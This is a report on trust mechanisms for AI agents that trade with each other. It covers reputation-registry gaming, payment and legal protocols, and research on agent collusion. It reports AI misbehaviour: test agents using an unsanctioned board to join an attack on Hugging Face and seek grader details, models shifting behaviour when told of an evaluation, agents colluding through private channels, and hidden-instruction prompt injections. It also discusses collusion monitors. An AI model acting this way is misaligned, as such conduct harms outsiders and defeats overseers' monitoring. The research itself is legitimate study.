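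The rules on tags and extreme values are the easiest to adopt, and some developers have already fixed scales in their own versions. The haulier could evade the payment requirement by buying its own traffic records from a second wallet, which would return the money to it minus fees. If an intermediary kept 5 per cent of every sale, $1,000 of invented sales would cost the haulier $50, which might still be worth paying for a large fraud.

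The filter by funder has the same faults as the test it is based on. It would limit the influence of honest customers who use the same exchange, and an attacker who knew the rule could avoid it by funding its wallets separately. Verified identities would be harder to fake, but requiring them would make the registry less open, and its openness is part of what distinguishes it from an ordinary marketplace. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested any of these changes, and they leave the effect on new agents to later research.

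*AgentValve* uses a network of limits on how much trust agents extend to each other, which does not depend on an accurate global score. A cheat can invent any number of members and have them vouch for each other, but this does not increase the total that honest agents extend to the group. If that total is $100 of credit, it remains $100 after the cheat adds a thousand members. The drawback is presumably that an honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet gets no credit either.

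### The registry as a raw record

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving comments, but they do not describe the comments. The main defence of the design is in the specification, where the proposers concede that false identities can inflate an agent's reputation. They say the registry contributes by making ratings public in a common format, and they expect others to build systems that decide which reviewers to believe. The current contract requires anyone who requests a summary to name the reviewers it should include.

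On this view, the average of all ratings is a poor test of the registry, because the specification warns against using that average. The public records also support this defence, because outsiders could not have traced the coordinated reviewers without them, whereas customers of a private marketplace usually have to trust the operator's account of how it treats false reviews.

Others have begun to interpret the record. The infrastructure company Quicknode runs a website that calculates its own reputation scores from it. A draft standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, would give registered agents a common risk score from 0 to 100. HOL's *Agent Feedback (ERC-8004)* describes a service that submits a rating only after a real chat session, for example one with a minimum number of messages, though two agents with the same owner could still exchange those messages.

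But interpretation only helps if there are ratings to interpret, and nearly nine in ten rated agents on Base had none left after the study's filter removed the coordinated reviewers. An agent that knows nothing about the haulier also probably knows nothing about the haulier's customers, so it has the same problem deciding which reviewers to trust. The defence would be more convincing if a widely used system for judging reviewers already existed, but the study found none.

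### Developments since May 2026

The standard has spread to more networks, but its validation registry lags behind the identity and reputation registries. The contracts that the 0G network's developers had added to the official list in June covered only identity and reputation (0G Labs, 2026). The study describes the validation registry as still pending on the three main networks, so agents there have customer ratings but not the stronger checks that the proposers intended for high-stakes tasks.

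Two more draft standards for agents entered Ethereum's repository in October, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026). They cover group decisions and links to agents' skills, tasks and identities. ERC-8004 is still a proposal.

Newer figures come from ASPERN, a company that sells data on agents' finances. In October it counted 941,317 registrations, of which 22 per cent had a readable description. ASPERN does not say which networks the count covers, so the difference from the study's 173,473 can't be read as growth. Having a readable description is also a weaker requirement than having a valid file that lists a service. When the company contacted 2,579 computers that host agents, only 683 answered.

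Its count of ratings resembles the earlier one. Ten addresses had written 42 per cent of 735,701 ratings, and about 75,000 of the 93,000 rated agents had only one rater. Unlike the funding test, these figures don't depend on guessing who owns a wallet. A better average could do little at present, because most rated agents have only one reviewer and a median would still reflect only that reviewer's opinion.

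## Payment mandates, escrow and legal terms for agent transactions

A registry such as ERC-8004 can help a buyer's agent choose a seller, but other protocols handle the sale. Suppose the retailer's agent wants to buy a week of the haulier's traffic records. It has to reach the haulier's agent, show that somebody authorised the purchase, pay, and have some recourse if the file is worthless. Companies have built or proposed a separate protocol for each of these steps. Most of these protocols establish who authorised the buyer's agent and how much it may spend, but few help the retailer if the haulier's agent cheats.

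### Reaching the seller and proving who is buying

The two agents can exchange messages through A2A (Agent2Agent), an open-source protocol. An agent advertises its services in a public file called an agent card, and other agents send it requests in a common format. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared downloads and programming activity for competing protocols in November 2026, and found that communication had largely converged on A2A and access to tools on the protocol MCP.

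Agents that use the same format can still interpret its terms differently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to two organisations. "A week of records" might mean seven days to the retailer and five working days to the haulier, and neither agent would notice. A hostile agent could exploit such a difference.

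The haulier may want proof that a real company is behind the request before it quotes a price. x401, a draft protocol launched by the identity company Proof, lets a website demand that proof. Buchner and Agarwal describe the exchange in *x401*. The haulier's server answers the agent's first request by asking for a particular credential, such as proof that the buyer is a registered company. The agent passes this demand unaltered to a digital wallet that holds the retailer's credentials. If the retailer consents, the wallet returns a proof tied to that demand, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere. The agent then repeats its request with the proof attached, and the haulier decides whether to trust the credential's issuer.

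The proof concerns the retailer more than its agent. Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* describes x401 as binding identity and authorisation together, but the draft lets each service decide whether to identify the agent as well. The party that wants access also gives proof to the party that controls it, but not the reverse, so the retailer would need another way to check the haulier.

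Proof's *Introducing x401* gives a legal reason for collecting such proof. American law allows software agents to form contracts if the action can be legally attributed to the person it binds. The haulier could therefore use the proof if the retailer later denied placing the order. Version 0.2.0 of x401 is still a draft, though its reviewers include employees of Visa, Okta and OpenAI.

### Signed limits on a purchase

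The haulier now knows that the retailer exists, but still needs evidence that the retailer wanted this purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), available as an extension of A2A, provides this evidence through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the buyer's agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary software, with no language model involved, to show mandates to the user for signature and carry out every check.

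Suppose the retailer's manager wants a week of records by Friday for at most $150 and won't be present to approve the final purchase. The process runs as follows:

1. The agent drafts one mandate for the purchase and one for the payment. They contain the manager's limits and the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. The manager signs both.
2. The haulier sends a signed offer that states the item and the price.
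3. The agent completes the mandates for this offer, adds the offer's hash and signs them with its own key.
4. The retailer's payment provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment credential. The haulier's software checks the purchase mandate against its offer and the manager's limits.
5. The haulier's payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this purchase and takes the money. The retailer's agent receives signed receipts for the purchase and the payment.

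The limits protect the retailer mainly from its own agent. If a hostile web page leads the agent to attempt a $500 payment, the checks in the fourth step should block it. But software can enforce only limits that somebody has defined precisely. Even if a developer added a limit such as "at least 500 roads", the haulier's software would check it against the offer, not against the file the haulier later sends.

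A limit can also be out of date. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer who authorises $20,000 by mistake and corrects it to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. A signed mandate could cause the same problem until it expires, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents confirm their authority just before committing, and that principals have a cooling-off period in which to intervene.

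Version 0.2 of AP2, which Google released on 28 April 2026, added support for purchases with no person present, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards for secure sign-in. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a FIDO working group will develop a specification from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard framework that, like AP2, records a user's instructions and approvals. AP2 does not yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent.

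### Payment on request

AP2 does not prescribe a means of payment. x402 lets an agent pay for each web request separately. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a long-standing but rarely used web status code. When the retailer's agent requests a file, the haulier's server replies with a price. The agent pays and repeats the request with evidence of payment, and the server returns the file. The payment is in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency. Neither side needs an account with the other, which suits small purchases between strangers.

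Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, is a core contributor to x402. One of its executives told Help Net Security that USDC settles nearly all x402 payments. The executive's claim doesn't include the total for x402 payments, and Circle has a commercial interest in promoting USDC.

### Authority is not a promise

The haulier can now verify that the retailer authorised the purchase and has paid, but this doesn't change what the haulier gains by cheating. If both agents in the original data swap had flawless mandates, an agent that cheated while the other was honest would still get 3, and mutual honesty would still not be an equilibrium. A mandate shows that a principal gave its own agent permission, but it isn't a promise that the other side can hold anyone to.

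The haulier's signed offer is the closest thing to a promise in AP2, since the haulier can't later deny what it offered or at what price. The offer, mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves resolving the dispute to others. Much of the evidence favours the seller, because it stops the retailer from claiming that it never ordered the file. x401 provides only proof about the buyer, and Verifiable Intent appears to provide only a record of what the user wanted.

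Proof of authority is still useful because a promise has little value if nobody can tell who made it. If the retailer's agent exceeded its powers, for example, the retailer might not be bound by the deal.

### Escrow with a judge

Escrow gives the haulier a reason to keep its promise by withholding payment until it delivers the traffic records. A smart contract can't verify that the records are genuine, so someone has to judge whether they are.

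*ADRP* (2026) describes one such arrangement. It is a draft that a company submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one.

ADRP adds an "arbitration mandate" to the mandates in AP2. Each principal signs one when deploying its agent, accepting a pool of arbitrators, a governing law and a fee schedule before any dispute arises. A firm that both buys and sells has a reason to choose fair arbitrators at that point, because it doesn't yet know which side of a dispute it will be on.

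If the retailer's agent finds a fault, it can raise a flag, which expires unless the retailer confirms it in time. Only the retailer itself can file a binding dispute, and it pays a fee to do so. The parties add their evidence to a record that nobody can rewrite. The process ends with an order to release the money to the haulier, refund it to the retailer or split it between them.

### Terms that a court can check

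A judge also needs to know what the parties agreed. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that resolves commercial disputes, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) on 24 June 2026. Google, IBM and Circle are among its founding contributors.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a way for agents to record which legal terms apply to a transaction. For example, before a retailer's agent commits to a deal with a haulier, it downloads the terms of sale and checks them against a hash that the haulier has quoted. The payment record includes the hash, and both firms keep a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either firm can prove which terms applied by recalculating the hash from its copy and comparing it with the one in the payment record. The terms can name the governing law and the procedure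 for disputes.

The association notes that LCP supplies evidence for a legal system that already recognises contracts between machines, but does not itself make an agreement enforceable. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, allows software agents to form contracts without anyone reviewing them, and a United Nations model law of 2024 applies the same principle to international trade. LCP does not cover mistakes by the AI model or cases where an agent exceeds its authority.

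A seller can comply with LCP without providing this proof. A version of Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* published before the launch requires only a small file at a fixed web address with a link to the terms. The hash, explicit acceptance and a dispute procedure are optional, and correspond to the protocol's second, third and fourth levels.

At the first level, agents may store the file for up to 24 hours. If the haulier replaces the document behind the link after the retailer has downloaded it, the two firms will hold different terms and may be unable to prove which applied. The first level also relies on browsewrap, a legal doctrine under which a buyer accepts reasonably available terms by going ahead with the purchase. A court might still have to decide whether a link the agent never opened was enough. A cautious retailer could refuse to buy below the fourth level, and one of the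 protocol's examples shows a buyer whose policy requires a route to dispute resolution.

The protocols differ in what they tie together and in how they treat a seller that breaks its word:

| Protocol | What it ties together | Who can rely on it | If the seller sends a worthless file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Messages between agents | Neither side | No remedy |
| x401 | The buyer's credential and the seller's demand for it | Seller | No remedy |
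| AP2 | The user's limits, the agent's key, the seller's offer and the payment | Both sides and their payment companies | Evidence, but no procedure |
| x402 | A payment and a web request | Seller | The payment stands unless the seller refunds it |
| ADRP | Money in escrow and an arbitrator's order | Both sides | Refund, split or release |
| LCP with all four levels | Exact terms, acceptance and the payment | Both sides | Evidence and an agreed procedure |

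### What the retailer can recover

If each point in the data swap is worth $100, the retailer values the records at $200 and the haulier gives up $100 by sharing them. At a price of $150, an honest sale leaves each firm $50 better off. If the haulier sends invented figures instead, it keeps the whole $150 and the retailer loses $150.

With payment on request, the haulier has the money before the retailer opens the file. The mandate caps the loss at $150 but doesn't return any of it. The retailer could post a bad rating, or reduce the risk by buying one day's records at a time for about $21. It could then stop after the first bad file, if it can recognise one that quickly, but the haulier would still have reason to cheat on the last day.

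Suppose the payment is held in escrow and the judge detects a worthless file with probability q. A haulier that cheats is paid only when the judge misses it, so it expects (1 − q) × $150. This is less than the $50 it would earn honestly if q is greater than two thirds. If the judge is less reliable, the haulier would also have to put up a deposit that it loses if caught. With a deposit of D dollars, honesty is more profitable when q × (150 + D) is greater than 100. If the judge catches six worthless files in ten, the deposit would have to be about $17.

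The retailer can also cheat, by claiming that a good file is worthless. It already has the data, so a refund would give it the records for free. Suppose the judge wrongly rules that one good file in ten is worthless. A false claim then recovers $15 of the $150 price on average, so a non-refundable filing fee of $20 makes it unprofitable. Honest claimants also pay the fee. If the judge correctly identifies eight worthless files in ten, a cheated retailer gets back $120 on average and pays the fee, for an expected loss of $50.

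How well legal terms work depends more on the size of the deal. If a claim costs $500 in fees and staff time, the retailer won't pursue $150, and a haulier that knows this can ignore the terms. But if the haulier sends worthless files every week for a year, the retailer has $7,800 to recover, and a claim is worth making when its chance of success is above about 6 per cent.

The table assumes that true claims succeed 80 per cent of the time, that the losing haulier pays, and that the retailer makes no false claims:

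| Arrangement | Haulier's profit from real files | Haulier's expected profit from worthless files | Retailer's expected loss if cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on request, one week | $50 | $150 | $150 |
| Escrow with a judge, one week | $50 | $30 | $50 |
| Legal terms, one week | $50 | $150 | $150 |
| Legal terms, one year | $2,600 | $1,560 | $2,060 |

The Legal Context Protocol similarly lets the parties choose between arbitration, escrow, reputation and checks before payment, based on the value of the deal, their trust in each other and the cost of recourse. Legal terms have a clear advantage for large deals because they can cover losses beyond the price. If the false records led the retailer to order food that spoiled, it could claim for the food, whereas escrow can pay out only what somebody has deposited. But the retailer would have to find the defendant, and the defendant would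 have to be able to pay.

Under either arrangement, the retailer has to prove what it received. The hash in LCP identifies the terms and the one in AP2 identifies the offer, but neither identifies the delivered file, so the haulier could claim that the retailer had altered it. The firms could address this by having the haulier also sign a hash of the file. The signature would show which figures the haulier sent, but only independent evidence, such as another company's traffic counts, could show that they were false.

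### Agreements and infrastructure

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by the minimum governance the agents share, which helps show how such protections fit together. One organisation may run every agent, several organisations may accept the rules of a shared marketplace, or there may be no common authority.

In a shared marketplace, each organisation controls its own agents, and two further layers apply to everyone. The agreement layer binds the organisations through standards of conduct, common definitions and clauses on resolving disputes. The infrastructure layer consists of the technical systems the agents use, such as message formats, shared logs and delays before a payment becomes final. LCP helps record the agreement, while x401, AP2 and x402 belong to the infrastructure layer.

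Reid and colleagues also recommend considering commitment devices and reputation systems at the infrastructure layer to counter deceptive bargaining, such as "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. They note that reputation can reinforce itself, because an agent in good standing attracts more business and therefore more ratings, whatever the quality of its work.

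Without a common authority, nobody can impose an agreement layer. Two strangers could use LCP to attach an agreement to a single deal, which might partly make up for this. Reid and colleagues are more cautious and advise treating every unknown agent as a possible attacker, however cooperative it seems at first. An organisation can reduce its risk by restricting what its agent may do or by dealing only through infrastructure it trusts.

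Their study catalogues possible controls without testing how well they work, but it reports experiments that show how an agent might bypass them. The security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat channel and take messages there from an attacker's bot. If the retailer's agent moved its negotiation to such a channel, AP2's checks would help only if the agent's payment provider refused to pay without a mandate. Hidden instructions are common where agents read each other's posts. On the social platform Moltbook, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant them in 72 hours.

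Purchases between agents also seem to be rare so far. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted seldom deliberately connected agents to each other. Services that let agents buy from ordinary merchants are more developed. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders of two banks authorise an agent to pay. The merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase.

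### Who sets the standards

Several bodies share responsibility for this chain of protocols. FIDO is responsible for AP2 and Verifiable Intent, and Proof plans to submit x401 to it. x401 uses a format for requesting credentials from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body. Proof verifies people's identities to a level defined by NIST, the American standards institute. Several other organisations are also working on standards for AI, including the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

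One IETF working group is developing Web Bot Auth, which lets automated visitors to a website identify themselves cryptographically. Another is developing a way for publishers to state, but not enforce, how AI systems may use their content. Heather Flanagan, a consultant on identity standards, found less direct duplication between such groups than one might expect, and observes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026) that groups with "AI" in their descriptions are often solving different problems.

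There is more competition over identity and delegation, which Edwards considers the least settled part of the field. For example, *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), another individual draft submitted to the IETF, overlaps with x401. Under AAuth, an agent signs every request with its own key, whereas x401 mainly proves something about the person or company behind the agent. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, warns that without common standards, the industry's payment systems could end up incompatible.

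Edwards found that the most heavily announced specifications were often not the most widely used. Web Bot Auth, developed at Cloudflare, had the most downloads of any identity protocol in his comparison, but it shows only which agent is making a request, not whom the agent acts for or what it may do. Edwards runs two identity companies, so he has an interest in the question, and he acknowledges that some of the data are thin or come from vendors. Downloads are also a better measure of developers' interest than of completed purchases.

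China has announced its first national standard for connecting agents, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The seven-part standard includes a unified system for managing the identity of all AI agents. Estonia also plans to give agents digital identities.

### Privacy and central control

A unified system would make it easier to find the owner of an agent that cheats. It would also give whoever runs it power over which agents can take part, and might let them see what those agents do. x401 avoids a single issuer by letting each service choose which credentials to accept. But if most services chose the same few issuers, those issuers would have much of the same power.

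Agents without an identity from a recognised issuer could be shut out. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents that people run on their own machines. They still want every agent to have an identifiable responsible party, and they list one-per-person credentials as a possible defence against Sybil attacks.

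Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries about what such identifiers would reveal, because an agent's requests can disclose a person's aims and constraints as well as the sites they visit. Her example is someone who asks for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services can link the agent's activities, they can piece together information that none of them needed.

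AP2 reduces this risk by requiring agents to show each party only the limits that party has to check. Flanagan also notes that a service can often verify an agent's authority without learning whose authority it is. How much the parties can keep private about their identities depends partly on the recourse they want. If the haulier's payment is in escrow, the retailer can get a refund without knowing the haulier's name, but it would need to know who the haulier is to sue.

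## When agents cooperate against outsiders

Escrow and legal terms protect the parties to a deal, but people outside the deal can lose from it too. In the earlier example of two shops whose agents set prices, holding the agreed high price instead of undercutting it raises the sellers' total profit from 2 to 4. Buyers pay more and some stop buying, so suppose that they lose 3. Everyone together is then worse off by 1:

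| | Sellers' total profit | Change for buyers | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both undercut | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hold the price | 4 | −3 | 1 |

The contract that kept agents honest in the data swap, under which a lone defector pays its partner 2, works here unchanged. A reputation system would mark a seller that undercuts the others as a cheat, and other sellers could refuse to deal with it.

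Neither mechanism accounts for the buyers' loss. If buyers lose L, cooperation produces a net benefit for everyone combined only when L is less than 2, but a payment just above 1 sustains cooperation whatever L is. The harmful agreement may be easier to enforce than the useful one, because a program can compare two published prices but can't tell whether traffic records are genuine.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) cites an earlier definition of collusion, under which agents collude if they act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense, even without a secret agreement or an intention to harm. The paper's own test is whether outsiders, such as the platform's operator, judge that the agents' actions harm other agents or outside parties. Relying on the operator's judgement could be a problem if the operator takes a share of sellers' profits.

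Agents can also collude without exchanging messages. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which agents exchange strategic information, from implicit collusion, in which they arrive at the same strategy independently. Darius and colleagues give implicit collusion in an energy market as one of their hypothetical scenarios. They point out that behaviour that is good for each part of a system can be bad for the whole.

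### Why motives matter

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test shared messages on an unsanctioned board, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

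The investigators had AI agents tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 seemed to want information about the program that would score their test, and 21 seemed to want to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the tags closely. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

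Such sacrifices could mean that the agents valued the group's success for its own sake, or that they expected it to serve their own goals. Perrault and Wilder argue that these motives lead to different predictions. An agent that cares about a copy of itself should keep helping even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, whereas one that helps only because they share a goal should stop when their interests diverge.

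Suppose each seller's agent values the other seller's profit at w times its own. If the other agent holds the price, holding is worth 2 + 2w and undercutting is worth 3. If the other agent undercuts, holding is worth 3w and undercutting is worth 1 + w. Holding is better in both cases when w is greater than one half. Agents that care this much about each other would keep prices high without a contract, a reputation or any prospect of meeting again, so removing those mechanisms would protect buyers only from selfish agents.

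### Telling the motives apart

Perrault and Wilder set out the possible motives in a causal diagram. A model's choice depends on its own benefits and on any value it places on another model's interests for their own sake. Its own benefits can be direct, such as payment, or instrumental, such as a favour the other model may return. Its beliefs about its partner can affect both the instrumental benefits and its concern for the partner. For example, a model may benefit more from a partner with similar goals and also care more about that partner.

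If a model gives up credits so that its partner gets more, either motive could explain the gift. Researchers therefore have to change something that affects the two motives differently. Perrault and Wilder propose four designs:

| What researchers change | Informative result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for cooperation, such as whether others learn of the choice | A change in behaviour suggests instrumental reasons | Assumes that concern for the partner stays the same |
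| The reward, using preferred tasks instead of credits | Generosity in a single meeting suggests concern for the partner | Assumes that the tasks have little later use |
| The partner's description, but not its usefulness | A change in behaviour suggests concern for the partner | No change shows nothing |
| The partner's usefulness | No change suggests that instrumental reasons are absent | A change could come from either motive |

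Each design depends on assumptions that may be false, so researchers recommend combining several. A model may also misread or disbelieve what they tell it about its partner.

They tested the designs on three models in their simulation, where upkeep cost 10 credits a round and the platform would shut down any model instance whose balance fell below 0. The model chose between two packages of work, each specifying what the model and its partner would do and earn.

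In one choice, the model had 9 credits. It could earn 1 credit, which would leave it with 0 after upkeep, or give its partner work worth 10,000 credits and be shut down. In another, the model could earn 100 credits only by letting its partner shut down. To test tasks as rewards, some packages paid both models equally and differed only in which model got the preferred work.

The prompts described the partner in seven ways, including as the model's "continuation", its "fork", a model with similar goals, and a model that spent its spare credits on video games. Besides the versions with private and public choices, a third version included a notice that an evaluation would score models on their average credits over many runs.

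### What the three models did

GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as much as its own, and valued credits for other partners less. It was more willing to be shut down for a "continuation" than for a "fork", although both words described the same copy, which suggests that concern for the partner influenced its choices. With a continuation, it acted as if only their combined credits mattered, and it was often willing to let either of them be shut down to increase the total.

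It was more generous when its choices were public, which suggests that reputation mattered too. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it cooperated with partners it treated as close to itself mainly out of concern for them, and with others mainly for instrumental reasons.

GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture. It placed some value on keeping every kind of partner running, and about the same amount whether or not its choices were public. But it gave more credits and preferred work to less similar partners when future partners would know its choices.

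Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone. It accepted its own shutdown to keep partners running, and nearly always took less varied work so that theirs could be more varied. It also refused to let partners shut down for its own gain, though it was more willing to let the video-game player shut down. Publicity had little effect, so its cooperation seems to have been mostly non-instrumental. However, one of its shutdown results rests on only five answers, because it refused 43 of the 48 requests.

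Announcing an evaluation changed how all three models behaved. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less generous. Fable began to value credits for copies of itself more than credits for other models, and became more willing to let copies shut down in exchange for credits. This could be a sensible way to raise the average score of models that all behave as Fable does.

Changes in framing affect current models so sharply that Perrault and Wilder present the experiment mainly as a test of their methods. They expect future models to have more stable dispositions, because developers will want agents that behave consistently when they work with others.

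None of the choices in the experiment affected anyone outside the pair. An agent that values another seller's profit as much as its own has a w of 1, which is enough for it to hold the price if it ignores the buyers. If it gave the buyers equal weight, it would prefer competition, with a total of 2, to collusion, with a total of 1. The experiment can't show whether a generous model would ignore the buyers or give them equal weight.

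Reading a model's reasoning would not always have revealed its motives. When GLM 5.3 changed its behaviour, it usually mentioned the relevant reason in its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's developer provides only summaries of the model's reasoning, and these omitted or understated several changes.

### Comparing words with actions

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for collusion in the messages and actions of agents working in teams with a common goal, such as dividing software tasks among engineers or scheduling hospital patients. The agents discussed their plans on a public channel and then acted. To see whether privacy would lead to collusion, the researchers also gave two agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. In another version, the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

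The actions were measured by regret, the difference between what an agent earned and the most it could have earned given what the others did. If the pair missed out on an average of 1 point each and the other agents on 4, the pair's advantage was 3 points. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. On a sample of 36 transcripts, it agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual human rater did.

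The table shows how many of the 19 models changed compared with a team that had no private channel:

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage increased | 11 | 15 |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 | 15 |

The figure of 11 is weak evidence that privacy alone led to collusion, because about half the models would show an increase by chance even if the private channel had no effect. On average, the pair's advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The channel did have a clear effect on what the agents said, as the collusion score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

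Some models may be exceptions. In 50 paired runs with GPT-4.1 mini, the private channel increased the pair's advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for its high score in the first test.

They also found what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but often choose harmless actions. Kimi K2 agents told to favour their pair gained no significant advantage even when they acted first, although better choices were available. A monitor that read only messages would have flagged these cases, while one that measured only results would have missed an attempt that a more capable pair might have carried out.

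Success also depended on the agents' power. In the hospital, pairs that included the agent controlling shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while pairs of department agents often lacked the means.

These audits depend on a known common goal and on knowing which agents to watch. In a market, competing sellers are supposed to pursue their own profits rather than a common goal, and it isn't known in advance which of them to watch. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra discussion.

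An agent's actions also don't show whether it understood that it was harming others. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing this by telling agents that a secret tool is unfair to their competitors, then recording separately whether they accept it and how they use it. The test also includes fair tools for comparison, which could help distinguish agents willing to gain unfairly from those that accept any tool.

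### Opening the records

Outsiders can object to an agreement only if they can find out about it. Nakamura and colleagues tested a monitor that read a private channel between agents and reported any coordination to the whole team. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 mini agents told to favour their pair, the monitor reduced the pair's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. In a separate test, the researchers gave all agents a reliable record of one agent's availability while colluding agents spread false claims about it. Agents believed the claims in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none with it.

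An open record could make fines more effective against the two sellers. Each gains 1 when both hold the price instead of undercutting, so the expected fine has to exceed 1 to deter them. If a regulator detects one agreement in ten, the fine for each seller must be above 10. If access to the sellers' contracts and messages lets it detect half of the agreements, a fine above 2 is enough.

Publishing records can help sellers collude, because each can see at once when the other lowers its price. Publicity also made GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 more generous to their partners, which would hurt buyers if those partners were other sellers. A regulator could reduce these risks by keeping the detailed records confidential or publishing them after a delay.

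### Letting outsiders object

Under the arbitration system in ADRP, only the parties to a deal can bring a dispute. A platform could also give people harmed by the deal standing to bring a claim. If the buyers recover their loss of 3 with probability p, the sellers expect a total of 4 − 3p from holding the price. If p is greater than two thirds, this is less than the 2 they get by competing. If the sellers had to pay double damages, p would only need to be greater than one third.

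Individual buyers may have little reason to file a claim. If each point is worth $100 and 3,000 buyers share the loss equally, each loses 10 cents, far less than any likely filing fee. A consumer association or regulator would have to act for them.

It also matters whether outsiders can veto a deal or only claim compensation. Suppose the original data swap costs a neighbouring business 0.1 because of extra traffic. With a veto, that business could block a joint gain of 2 or demand most of it in return for consent. If it could only claim compensation, the two firms could pay it 0.1 and go ahead. The rules would also have to define which losses count. A rival haulier may lose customers because the swap improves the two firms' service, but making the firms compensate it would discourage them from competing.

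### Limiting what agents can contract

A platform could refuse to enforce certain agreements, such as payments between competitors that depend on the prices they charge. Software can check a contract's formal terms before it takes effect, so the platform could act before buyers lose money. But sellers could disguise the payment as a fee for something else, or put the contract on an open blockchain where no operator can refuse it.

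Agents might not need a contract to keep prices high. If they expect at least a 50% chance of meeting again, the threat of a price war can be enough. Monitoring their conduct, as the governance graph did in the simulated market, can detect collusion that a ban on contracts would miss.

A platform also can't tell much from a contract's form about how it affects outsiders. Agents that share an online service might each promise to limit their requests and to pay if they exceed the limit. Two sellers might make the same kind of promise about how many goods they produce. The limit on requests keeps the service working, while the limit on goods raises prices. The platform has to know who else each contract affects to tell the two apart.

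### The burden on useful cooperation

The main objection to these safeguards is that they would also block harmless agreements. The monitor in *Colosseum*, for example, was instructed to flag private coordination over tasks regardless of its effect on other agents. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues cite as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which could just as well be ordinary teamwork. They tested the monitor on pairs told to collude, so the result does not show how often it would interrupt useful coordination.

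Even a fairly accurate monitor could do more harm than good if it blocked everything it flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contracts are like the sellers' agreement and the rest are like the data swap, with no effect on outsiders. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the harmful contracts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the useful ones will flag 45 harmful contracts and 95 useful ones. Counting everyone affected, blocking a harmful contract prevents a loss of 1, while blocking a useful one forfeits a gain of 2. The monitor would therefore prevent losses of 45 but forfeit gains of 190.

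If a reviewer could sort the 140 flagged contracts correctly at a cost of 0.1 each, the review would cost 14 and still prevent the loss of 45. But review would take time and might expose business secrets, and it would be less reliable when harm is hard to measure.

With the same error rates, blocking every flagged contract would be worthwhile only if more than about 18 per cent of all contracts were harmful. A ban is therefore easier to justify for a narrow class of agreements that usually cause harm, such as payments that punish a competitor for lowering its price. For agreements to share data or divide work, review or compensation would hinder useful cooperation less than a ban.

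## Test economies and ARIA's Arena

Researchers have tested most of these mechanisms and safeguards in small games with fixed moves and known payoffs. This makes comparison easy, because researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same, as in CoopEval. But a rule that works in such a game may fail in a market.

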